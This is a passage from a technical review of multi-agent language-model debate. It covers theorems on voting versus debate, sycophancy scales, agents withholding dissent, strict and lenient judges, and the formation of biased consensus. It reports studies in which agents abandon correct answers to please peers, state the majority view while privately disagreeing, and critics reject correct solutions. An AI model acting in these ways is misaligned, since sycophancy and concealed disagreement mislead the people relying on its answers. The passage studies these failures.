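To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the mean accuracy of the five agents through all-to-all debates and described the curves as essentially flat. For Qwen, that is a fair description of four or five of the seven benchmarks. Formal logic and school mathematics look different:

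| Agent accuracy (Qwen) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 49.4% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 41.6% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 77.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Passage continuation | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

The formal logic set has only 126 questions, and accuracy can drift by chance under a martingale. But accuracy fell at every step, by nine points in total, which would seldom happen if it had no tendency to rise or fall. On arithmetic, Llama's agents instead gained more than six points between rounds 1 and 2.

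The curves probably also leave out the largest change. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on school mathematics, but the corresponding curves begin at 54.0% and 77.4%. Most likely, "round 1" means the round after the agents first read one another's responses. If so, the average agent's arithmetic score fell 27 points after the first exchange, although the theorem predicts no change.

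Choi and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They repeated each round five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy after the round with the accuracy before it. On formal logic, the two never differed by more than 2.3 points. However, they ran this test on the ring, where the theorem's condition can fail, not on the all-to-all debates in which accuracy had dropped.

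A plausible reason for the drift is that real agents read reasoning, and right and wrong reasoning may not be equally persuasive. If a wrong derivation is easier to follow than a right one, agents move towards the wrong answer. The count model excludes this effect because it gives every answer the same weight.

### Near-unanimity

The count model also tends to produce less agreement than many debates reach. With initial counts of 3 and 2, the chance that all five agents give the same answer is 8.8% before the debate and 12.3% after one round. It never exceeds about 18%, however long the debate lasts, because each round adds five answers to a growing total and so changes the agents' beliefs less. Shrinking the initial counts almost to zero, so that agents rely only on what they read, raises this limit to about 33%.

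Observed agreement is often far higher. Nearly all the initially split groups in Batra and colleagues' experiments became unanimous. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents decide which of two responses was better. By round 2, the groups had gathered at two extremes, with all seven agents right or all seven wrong. But some of Choi and colleagues' Qwen groups were still split after five rounds of debate on formal logic. The groups' votes were right 47.6% of the time and their average agent 40.5% of the time, and these rates would be equal if every group were unanimous.

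The model falls short because its agents answer at random in proportion to their beliefs. An agent with a belief of 0.7 in one answer keeps giving the other 30% of the time. If identical agents always gave the answer with the highest count, they would be unanimous after one all-to-all round, but the proof would no longer apply.

Near-unanimity is evidence against this particular way of updating, but it is compatible with constant average accuracy. If every agent copies a randomly chosen member of the group in each round, the expected share of right answers never changes, yet the group eventually agrees. Starting from a two-to-one split, such a group settles on the majority's answer 67% of the time. Batra and colleagues observed 73% to 83%, so their agents favoured the majority somewhat more than random copying would.

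### A theorem that debate beats voting

Hu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues by letting agents learn from each other's reasoning. In their model, each agent works from an interpretation of the question, which they call a latent concept, and one interpretation is the true one. They prove that a vote after debate is more accurate than a vote before it under these conditions:

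1. An agent using the true interpretation is more likely to answer correctly than one using any other.
2. The question itself is more probable under the true interpretation.
3. No agent rules out any interpretation in advance.
4. Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent.
5. At least one of the first responses is more probable under the true interpretation than under any other.

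The argument uses Bayes' rule. An agent starts with some odds in favour of the true interpretation over a rival one. For each response it reads, it multiplies those odds by the probability of the response under the true interpretation divided by its probability under the rival. This ratio is above one for a response that meets condition 5, so the odds rise. Hu and colleagues infer that agents become more accurate in every round, and that the final vote is therefore more accurate than the first.

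Two steps in this argument do not hold in general. One good response raises the odds of the true interpretation, but the other responses may lower them by more. If one response is twice as probable under the true interpretation as under a particular wrong one, and each of the other six is twice as probable under that wrong one, the odds change by a factor of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32. The proof shows that a group does better with the good response than without it, but not that the group improves from one round to the next.

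The other problem is that the proof assumes the first vote is hardly more accurate than the average agent, and that any difference becomes negligible in large groups. Voting works because it can be much more accurate than the average agent. On arithmetic, for example, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 99%. If each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other, and the agents answer independently, adding agents widens this advantage until the vote is almost always right. A debate could therefore raise the agents' accuracy in every round and still end up less accurate than the first vote.

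The same paper's experiments gave mixed results, which would not happen if the conditions for the guaranteed improvement held. Seven agents debated for up to ten rounds on four text benchmarks, using four models. Debate beat the vote in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.2 points. Gemini-2.0-Flash gained on all four benchmarks, most on one that tests whether a response follows its instructions (77.8% to 81.8%). Llama-3.1-8B had the largest loss, from 81.8% to 74.0%, on judging whether statements about sport were plausible.

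The two theorems make different assumptions about whether a right answer has more influence than a wrong one. Choi and colleagues assume equal influence and find that debate brings no improvement. Hu and colleagues assume that reasoning carries evidence of the truth, and their theorem requires this evidence to outweigh anything that favors a wrong answer.

### Giving right answers more influence

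If debate does not tend to favour right answers, its designers can try to make it do so. Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to estimate how much this could help. Once an agent gave the right answer, the software stopped it from changing. Average accuracy after five rounds of all-to-all debate was then 82.9%, six points above the majority vote. Part of that gain comes from preserving lucky guesses. On the benchmark with only two options, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.7%.

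Without an answer key, the study used the majority answer instead. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it had matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both versions raised the accuracy of two-round debate from about 73% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from a vote without debate. This is not surprising, because these rules mostly protect the result of the first vote.

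*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proposes a debate in which supporting agents criticise a leader's reasoning and only the leader decides what to change. This breaks the symmetry that keeps expected belief constant, so expected belief can rise or fall. Accuracy improves only if the leader accepts valid criticisms more readily than invalid ones.

### Diverse first answers and trained confidence

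In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve both the answers that enter a debate and the weight that agents give them.

To make the first answers more diverse, Zhu and colleagues sampled ten candidates and chose five that included as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%. They prove that starting with more diverse answers can't reduce the chance of success, but they assume that this chance never falls as the number of distinct answers grows, which is most of what they need to prove. The count model gives reason to doubt that assumption, because if the selection replaces a repeated right answer with a rare wrong one, agents see the right answer fewer times and become less confident in it. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the diversity of the first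 answers and the gain from debating was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

For the weighting, each agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer. Models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding high confidence in right answers, low confidence in wrong ones, and correct answers after reading their peers' responses.

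The effect on the count model is easy to see. Return to the agent with counts of 3 and 2, and let it see three right answers and two wrong ones. If a right answer adds 1.2 to its count and a wrong one 0.7, the agent's belief rises from 0.6 to

(3 + 3.6) / (5 + 3.6 + 1.4) = 0.66.

Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief in the right answer increases whenever confidence and correctness are positively related. When wrong answers come with more confidence, belief in the right answer decreases, falling to 0.54 with weights of 0.8 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. When nearly every agent reports full confidence, as the Qwen agents did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, the weights are equal and the update reduces to plain counting.

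The table gives the average change in accuracy compared with a vote among five untrained agents. It covers eight test sets, two of which are subsets of another.

| Change against the vote, in points | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, 5 rounds | −3.6 | −1.6 |
| Diverse first answers | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Diverse first answers, training without confidence | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Trained confidence | +1.6 | +2.2 |
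| Diverse first answers and trained confidence | +2.4 | +2.5 |

The combination beat the vote on all eight sets for both models. Llama gained 6.2 points on graduate-level science questions that were not part of its training. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because diverse selection draws ten answers and a trained model might also do better at simple voting. A vote among ten answers would be a fairer baseline. The version trained without the confidence reward gives a rough check on the effect of training. Adding that reward raised scores by a further 1.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

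### Unreliable scores and regulated reading

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, argue against scoring each agent separately, because stated confidence is often too high and perplexity, which measures how improbable a response is under the model that wrote it, reflects fluency more than correctness. They warn that filtering responses by such scores may make agents conform more, because it can amplify a wrong answer that scores well.

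The test used groups of three Qwen3-8B agents. The table shows how often an agent with the right answer switched to a wrong one in the next round when the other two agents had agreed on that wrong answer.

| Harmful switches | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | School science | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 43.3% | 51.4% | 22.5% | 41.7% |
| Links chosen by confidence | 19.2% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
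| Responses filtered by perplexity | 32.7% | 70.9% | 62.5% | 31.0% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 12.5% | 18.3% | 14.2% | 18.3% |

The results support the warning about perplexity, which made harmful switching much more common on two of the four sets, but not about stated confidence, which reduced it on all four. The rates may be based on few cases, since on easy questions it is uncommon for one agent to be right while the other two share an error.

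Less conformity sometimes came with lower accuracy. On competition mathematics, choosing links by confidence also made agents less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the majority's correct one (59.6%, against 73.9% in ordinary debate), and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.3%.

Wu and colleagues' own method leaves the language models unchanged and trains two small controllers around them. After each round, the software measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One controller uses these similarities to choose which peers each agent reads next, and the other sets how random each agent's output is. During training, the controllers receive a reward when the group's final answer is correct, so they can learn which patterns of disagreement call for more or less contact between agents, even though similarity alone doesn't show which answer is right.

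In one example, three agents had to infer the number of loops in a physics diagram from an expression containing 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes a factor of 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent said three and the other two said six. The controller kept the first agent from reading the others' responses, and that agent confirmed its answer independently. One of the two mistaken agents read both peers' responses, rechecked the factor for each loop and changed its answer to three. The last agent did the same a round later.

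With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 72.3% on four mathematics sets, compared with 65.2% for a vote among three agents and 65.3% for ordinary debate. On four question-answering sets it scored 73.7%, compared with 68.2% for the vote and 65.5% for debate. It also beat a vote among sixteen independent samples by 5.7 points in mathematics and 6.8 in question answering, so extra attempts probably don't explain the gain. It used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate but more than twice as many as the three-agent vote.

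Some of what the controllers learn carries over to other subjects. With GPT-4o-mini, controllers trained only on school mathematics scored 76.0% on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 72.0% for ordinary debate and 83.5% for controllers trained on science questions. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method raised the mathematics average from 49.3% under ordinary debate to 62.6%. Wu and colleagues report no majority vote for that model, so it is unknown how much of the improvement a simple vote would have achieved.

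## Critics and judges that lean towards agreement or towards objection

Wu and colleagues' controllers changed what each agent read but not how readily it conceded, which a prompt can change directly. Language models have a trained tendency, called sycophancy, to agree with whoever they are talking to. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, varied this tendency on an eight-step scale to see how it affects a debate.

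### Eight levels of agreeableness

At level 8, the "peacemaker" end of the scale, the prompt made pleasing the other agents the main goal, ahead of accuracy. At level 1, the "troublemaker" end, it put accuracy first and allowed the agent to disagree. Despite the name, the troublemaker prompt did not instruct the agent to object, and neither did the prompt at any other level.

The debaters were copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They answered 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge test, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Each debate ran for five rounds, and in some, a Qwen3-32B judge chose one debater's answer at the end.

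Yao and colleagues' main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. It covers debates that begin split with at least one correct agent, and gives the share that do not end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. These are some of the CommonsenseQA results without any agreeableness prompt:

| Debaters | Accuracy, no judge | Collapse, no judge | Accuracy, judge | Collapse, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
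| Two Qwen | 83.6% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 35.5% |
| Three Qwen | 85.6% | 43.4% | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.9% | 43.3% | 86.7% | 59.1% |

A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, so the pairs without a judge did worse than one agent alone.

Yao and colleagues then tried every combination of levels for the pairs. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen agent and a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%. The widest range, 5.9 points, came from the same mixed pair on MMLU Pro.

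The paper recommends combining peacemakers with troublemakers. That mix did best in a debate among one Llama and two Qwen agents, but the Qwen–Llama pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both agents were troublemakers. The gains were also small. The best of the 45 Qwen combinations beat the unprompted pair by a quarter of a point, and the best of 45 tries would probably look slightly better by luck alone. The evidence against pairing two servile agents is stronger than the evidence for any particular mix.

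Changing the judge's own level made little difference. With three debaters, accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at about 86% to 87% across the scale. One likely reason is that the judge had to pick one of the debaters' answers, so it had no choice to make when they agreed.

### What the collapse rate and the sycophancy score count

A debate counts as a collapse if it ends in unanimous error or with the agents still split. A collapse rate of 81.7% therefore doesn't measure how fast the agents agreed, because it combines debates where they agreed too easily with debates where they never agreed.

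Counting split debates as collapses also makes the judge look more useful than it was. A debate with a judge can't end in a split, so adding a judge removes all collapses of that kind. When two agents disagree and one is right, choosing between their answers at random would fail half the time. With two Qwen debaters, the judge failed 41.3% of the time, which is better than chance but a much smaller improvement than the fall from 81.7% suggests.

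With three agents, the judge raised the collapse rate in two of the four groups tested, but accuracy rose in both. The two columns may not cover the same debates. Yao and colleagues describe the rate with a judge as how often the judge sides with a wrong answer when the debaters disagree and a right answer is available. This could exclude disagreements the debaters had already settled.

The collapse rate covers only questions on which the two agents initially disagreed and one of them was correct. On MMLU Pro, same-model pairs collapsed on about 10% of all questions. Since the collapse rate was about 62%, only about one question in six began with such a split.

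To connect collapse with sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and score each agent from 0, for independent reasoning, to 100, for pure echo. Across the CommonsenseQA settings, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. The scoring method may produce part of that correlation, because the prompt directed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that drops a correct answer for its partner's wrong one fits that description, whatever its reason. Scoring agents that switched from a wrong answer to a right one would help test this. If they scored just as high, the score would be measuring switches rather than sycophancy.

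### Agreeing in public only

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each agent for its answer twice, once as a statement to the group and once in a separate query, with a promise that nobody would see the answer. An agent withholds dissent if its private answer differs from the majority's but it states the majority's answer to the group. This method avoids asking a model to interpret the transcript.

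Their mathematical model shows when this matters. Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. Let c be the chance that an agent in the minority withholds its answer, and a the chance that it then adopts the majority's answer in private too. Let γ be the net rate at which visible dissent corrects agents, that is, corrections minus changes for the worse. The correct minority grows if

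(1 − c)γ > ca,

where the left side is correction through open dissent and the right side is loss through conformity. The two sides are equal at the critical withholding rate,

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate c* is about 55%. If agents withhold 30% of the time, correction (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) outweighs loss (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), and the minority can win over the group. If they withhold 70% of the time, correction falls to 0.18 and loss rises to 0.35, so the minority dies out. If a is zero, c* is 1, so agents that keep quiet without adopting the majority's answer don't make the group's mistake permanent.

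The main experiment used a task in which each agent holds some of the clues and the group can find the answer only by pooling them. Mansuri and colleagues told some groups to answer honestly and others to value cohesion. Cohesion instructions made agents withhold more, and groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above the critical rate. To test whether withholding caused the smaller gains, they then set the withholding rate themselves in four models. Making agents always withhold nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Preventing withholding helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public as in private.

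Models that reason at length before answering withheld less, but they privately adopted the majority's answer more often, so telling them to speak up would not be enough. Turning the reasoning off increased the gain from discussion.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked at the models' internal activity rather than their private answers, which are still outputs. It used questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. When agents gave in to a unanimous majority, their activity often still represented the country behind their original answer, along with the one behind the majority's answer. The original country showed up even when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer from it, so the model may be working the country out again from the question rather than remembering it. Either way, a unanimous vote can overstate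 how far the agents have come to agree.

Mansuri and colleagues' model requires γ to be positive, which means that agents that reconsider after seeing dissent end up right more often than not. This is less likely when the dissent comes from a critic that objects to good answers.

### A strict judge and a lenient judge

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a bias towards objection in judges that score text. Two copies of a model scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries from 1 to 5. The strict judge was told to assume the text was flawed, and the lenient judge to give it the benefit of the doubt. After scoring alone, they spent four rounds exchanging scores and reasons. The result was the average of their last scores.

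Song and colleagues compared this debate with a single judge and ran three variations to find the cause of any difference. The first used the strict judge alone, the second had two neutral judges debate, and the third kept the strict and lenient roles but showed each judge only the other's reasons, not the numbers. The table shows averages over six models. "Error" is the root-mean-square distance from the human scores, and "ranking" is the rank correlation with them, which is 1 when the order is identical.

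| | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Essays: ranking | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Strict and lenient | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 3.83 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
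| Same, numbers hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 3.67 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

When the strict and lenient judges debated, they ended closer to the strict judge's scores. On the essays, the lenient judge averaged 3.57 when scoring alone and the strict judge averaged 2.73. The debate ended at 2.90, about 80% of the way from the lenient score to the strict one. On the summaries, it ended about 70% of the way.

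Song and colleagues put this down to the dominance of the strict role, and they argue that the lenient prompt has only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect. That comparison uses the human average as its zero point, and even the neutral judge scored below the human raters. Measured from the neutral judge, the lenient prompt raised scores by 0.23 on the essays and 0.29 on the summaries, while the strict prompt lowered them by 0.61 and 0.26. On the summaries the two prompts were therefore about equally strong, and the debate still ended closer to the strict judge. (The single judge's prompt for summaries also contained the word "strict", which probably made the lenient shift look larger and the strict one smaller.)

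The instructions for later rounds may explain some of the downward pull on the essay scores. They allowed the strict judge to raise scores it had set too low, but ordered the lenient judge to lower scores it had given without evidence. For the summaries, the instructions ordered both judges to correct themselves, and the debate ended only 0.12 below the midpoint, compared with 0.25 for the essays. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

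The claim that roles, rather than interaction, cause most of the damage is true of how high the scores are but not of how they rank the texts. A strict judge working alone marked everything down, which a user could correct by adding a constant, but it ranked the texts almost as well as a neutral judge. Ranking got worse when judges debated, and on the essays this happened even with two neutral judges. Those two were copies of one model with the same prompt at temperature zero, so they must have started from nearly identical scores. Their debate was close to one judge thinking again, and it gives little evidence about what happens when two neutral judges really disagree.

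Using different models for the two roles did not fix the problem, but the error depended a good deal on which model played which role. The error on the essays was 1.14 with Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma3-27B as the lenient one, and 0.75 with the roles swapped.

### Critics that reject correct answers

A low mark on an essay is a matter of opinion, but a critic that rejects a correct answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, so researchers can count these errors and measure the harm they do. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems, and it got 52 right. Three reviewers then read the same solutions without knowing the answers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, the solver read the criticism and could revise once.

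| Reviewer | Same model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

The model reviewing its own work caught the most errors but also rejected a third of its correct answers, 18 in all. The vulnerability rate was only 6% because the solver kept its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If it had done so in all 18, accuracy would have fallen to 43% (52 − 18 + 9).

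The harm a critic does is thus the product of two rates: how often it objects to correct answers (35%) and how often the solver then abandons them (17%). An over-critical reviewer does little harm when the solver is stubborn but a great deal when the solver is sycophantic, so testing either agent alone can miss the danger.

Tanveer's study is a pilot with one solver. The 6-point gain from self-review could be due to chance, though the 12-point gain from review by gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be. The count of one false rejection by gpt-oss-20b may be slightly too low, since 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

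The wording of an objection also seems to matter. In a small test in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", while models that the paper classes as compliant abandoned none. GPT-5.2 also abandoned none when a critique addressed its reasoning without claiming that its earlier answer was wrong. With 20 cases per model, these rates are rough, but they suggest that merely hinting at an error can make a model abandon more correct answers than a detailed critique would.

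A critic may repeat a false objection even after the solver has answered it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a case from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, in which a Claude Opus critic worked out the same row of the grid as the solver. The critic then misread a 6 in the solver's answer as a 7 and objected that colour 7 was not allowed. When the solver quoted the row again, the critic repeated its objection without rereading the row.

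In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) showed three small models the reference answer and had them decide whether a student's answer was correct. If the models disagreed, each reviewed its own verdict, criticised the others' and revised, for up to five rounds. With three copies of Qwen3-4B, correct agents switched to their peers' incorrect verdict in 35% to 40% of the cases that began in disagreement.

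Laddha and colleagues blame the critique step, but they did not run the debate without it, and the same prompt also invited agents to defend their verdicts. Agents in the other experiments gave way to peers without a critique step. The damage was also smaller than the rate suggests, since the group scored 87.0% and one copy working alone scored 87.8%. With three agents and two possible verdicts, a correct agent that faces two opponents has already lost the majority vote, so giving way does not change the group's answer.

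The same study tested strict and lenient prompts on judges working alone. The strict prompt cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, because it began to reject correct answers. The lenient prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, because it accepted wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points under either prompt. Phi-4-mini lost only 1.4 points when it had to give a one-word verdict, so most of its loss appeared when it could write out reasoning that led it away from a correct judgement. A strong judge with a reference answer seems hard to bias by prompt, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding about their much larger judge.

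### An appointed dissenter

Teams with no critic can fail by not discussing the question. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined two existing systems in which agents play medical specialists. On hard exam questions, the agents reached a final answer without real discussion in 61% to 89% of cases.

Their remedy is the Catfish Agent, an agent whose job is to dissent. It watches for missing evidence, weak reasoning and early agreement, and it challenges the specialists, the moderator who makes the final decision, or both. As the group's agreement gets stronger, its tone moves from gentle questioning to outright challenge. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-4o on hard questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The last column covers only questions of medium difficulty.

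| Dissenter | Accuracy | Cases with no discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Challenges the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Challenges the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Challenges both, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Challenges both, graded tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

As expected, silence became rarer when one agent was instructed to break it. The 14-point gain in accuracy is more interesting, and it put the system far above the 37% that voting among independent answers achieved on the same questions. But the dissenter also adds model calls, and no group received the same number of extra calls from a cooperative agent, so the calls themselves may explain some of the gain. AFlow, which automatically searches for a good sequence of model calls, reached 48% without an appointed dissenter. On medical questions from MMLU, the full system scored 28.8%, slightly below voting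 at 30.1%.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the dissenter talked a team out of a correct answer. This is the most important figure to have before adding a dissenter to a medical system, because Tanveer's reviewers differed most on it. Wang's dissenter may object more selectively than a reviewer told to be strict, since it can decide not to intervene, but the results do not measure this.

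### Speed of agreement and where it settles

Agents that lean towards agreement have the clearest effect on speed. Mansuri and colleagues' withholding rate, the share of dissenting agents that state the majority's answer in the next round, measures this almost directly. Instructions to value cohesion raised that share, while Du and colleagues' prompts encouraging agents to be more stubborn lengthened the debate. Both results concern what the agents state, and Ni and Zou's work is a reason not to assume that anything deeper changed as quickly.

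The best evidence on strict critics is the gap between Song and colleagues' two judges after each round. On the essays, the Qwen3.5-9B judges started one point apart, were 0.09 apart after one exchange, and then agreed almost exactly on scores far below the human raters'. The Gemma3-27B judges closed their gap more gradually, from 0.47 to 0.08, and their average stayed within a tenth of a point of the human average. The Gemma3-4B judges stayed about 0.6 apart throughout, yet their average was nearly as close to the human one. A strict judge therefore does not necessarily prevent fast agreement, and how fast the judges agreed was a poor guide to how well their scores matched the human raters'.

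These figures don't show whether the strict role sped up or slowed down agreement, because Song and colleagues give no matching figures for two neutral judges. Neutral copies would have started with hardly any disagreement. The opposing roles probably created most of the disagreement that the debate then removed.

Hiding the numbers made the judges converge less. After the same four rounds, they were on average 0.39 points apart on the essays instead of 0.18, and 0.22 apart on the summaries instead of 0.08. Their error also rose, whereas Du and colleagues found that slower agreement came with better answers. Slowing a debate down is therefore not enough on its own to improve the answers.

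The claim that an appointed dissenter slows agreement is inferred from the systems' rules. In Wang and colleagues' system, agreement among the specialists ends a discussion of moderate difficulty only after two challenges in a row fail to reopen it. This must prolong some discussions, but the paper does not count the rounds. Tanveer allowed only one revision, so the speed of agreement cannot be measured. On present evidence, a lean towards agreement makes groups agree sooner, and a strict judge changes the score on which they agree. Testing whether an objecting critic delays agreement, and for how long, would require running a debate with and without one on the same questions and counting the rounds to unanimity separately for right and wrong answers.

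## Groups that share a bias and settle on it quickly

Song and colleagues prompted the strict and lenient judges in their study to lean in opposite directions. Copies of one model with the same prompt usually lean the same way, so no member of the group has a reason to object. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) studied how debate affects the bias such copies share.

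### Share portfolios and self-preferring judges

In one task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, acted as a panel of financial advisers. Each proposed a portfolio of five assets for an investor with $10,000, then read the other proposals and revised its own. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money invested in US assets. In the other task, six identical agents compared two answers to the same question, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The agents were all GPT-3.5 in one version of the task and all GPT-4 in another. Here, bias meant favouring the answer from their own model.

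Both debates lasted seven rounds, and Okawa repeated them at sampling temperatures up to 1.5. At temperatures below about 0.5, a modest first-round bias became the group's position within one or two rounds. The advisers concentrated their money in US assets, the GPT-3.5 judges favoured GPT-3.5's answers, and performance fell in both tasks. At higher temperatures, the first-round bias had much less effect.

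The evidence that performance fell is stronger for the judges than for the portfolios, because Okawa scored the judges against human verdicts on 148 pairs of answers. A portfolio's score was its return minus that of a fund that tracks stock markets worldwide, measured between 7 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, a period Okawa acknowledges is short. Averaging over 50 runs does not make up for the short period, because all 50 faced the same five weeks of prices. If US shares had done unusually well in those weeks, the same bias would have raised the score.

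Self-preference is also harder to interpret in the GPT-4 judges, because GPT-4 was the stronger model and a judge that favours its answers will often be right.

Okawa did not include a control in which agents revised alone for seven rounds, so part of the move towards US assets might have happened without any exchange of proposals. In Shu's experiment, much of the agreement arose without such an exchange.

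### A model borrowed from magnetism

Okawa explains these results with an equation that physicists use for magnets. The atoms in a magnet behave like tiny needles that point up or down. Each needle tends to line up with the others, an outside field favours one direction, and heat makes them flip at random.

For agents choosing between options A and B, let m be the group's average position, which is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. It is 1 if everyone chooses A, −1 if everyone chooses B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. Then

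m(t + 1) = tanh[(J·m(t) + h) / T]

where J is conformity, h is the bias that all the agents share, and T is noise, for which Okawa uses the sampling temperature.

The tanh function comes from assuming that a single agent's odds of choosing A over B are e^(2x), where x = (J·m + h)/T. The agent's probability of choosing A minus its probability of choosing B is then exactly tanh x, which is almost equal to x when x is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when x is large in either direction.

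Take J = 1 and h = 0.05, and start from an even split:

| Round | m at T = 0.5 | Share choosing A | m at T = 2 | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% | 0.02 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 65% | 0.04 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.04 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 93% | 0.05 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 97% | 0.05 | 52% |

In round 1, J·m is zero, so the agents don't influence each other. After that, while m is small, each round multiplies m by J/T and adds h/T. At T = 0.5 the factor is 2, so m grows until tanh levels off and it settles at 0.97. At T = 2 the factor is one half, and m settles at about h/(T − J) = 0.05. The behaviour changes at J/T = 1. Well above that point, a group agrees quickly and ends up far more one-sided than its members were on their own.

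The shared bias h in the equation can also be helpful. Okawa's full version splits it into a pull towards the correct answer and a pull towards the biased one. If h is a slight tendency to be right, the same five rounds take the group from 55% right to 97% right, and raising the temperature would prevent that improvement too. Raising the temperature therefore helps only when the shared bias is towards a wrong answer, and the user usually doesn't know whether it is.

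A majority vote before any debate would not remove the bias either, because all the agents share it. If 1,000 agents each independently choose A with probability 55%, A wins the vote about 99.9% of the time.

### Why small groups change gradually

In an infinitely large group with no bias, m stays at zero while J/T is below 1 and starts to rise abruptly once J/T passes 1. Physicists call this a phase transition. Debates usually have between three and ten agents, and in groups that small, chance makes the change more gradual on both sides of the threshold.

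In the example at T = 0.5, each agent chooses A in round 1 with probability 55%. Among ten agents, A has a majority about half the time, B has one 26% of the time, and the rest are ties. Conformity amplifies whichever majority forms, so some groups end up agreeing on B, against their own bias. On the other side of the threshold, a small group rarely looks neutral, because Okawa measures the size of m regardless of its direction. That size averages 0.25 for eleven agents that choose by coin toss, but would average 0.025 for 1,000.

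The shared bias also makes the threshold less sharp, even in a very large group. With h = 0.05 and J/T = 1, m settles at about 0.5, partway between neutrality and unanimity.

Okawa looked for this gradual change in two artificial tasks with no right answer. Agents chose between the letters O and I, or assigned a job to either Jane or John, and Okawa added a bias of known size by raising the model's score for one option. As expected, even a weak added bias led to near-unanimity at low temperature with GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama-405B and DeepSeek-V3, within a few rounds in Llama's case. The effect faded smoothly as temperature rose.

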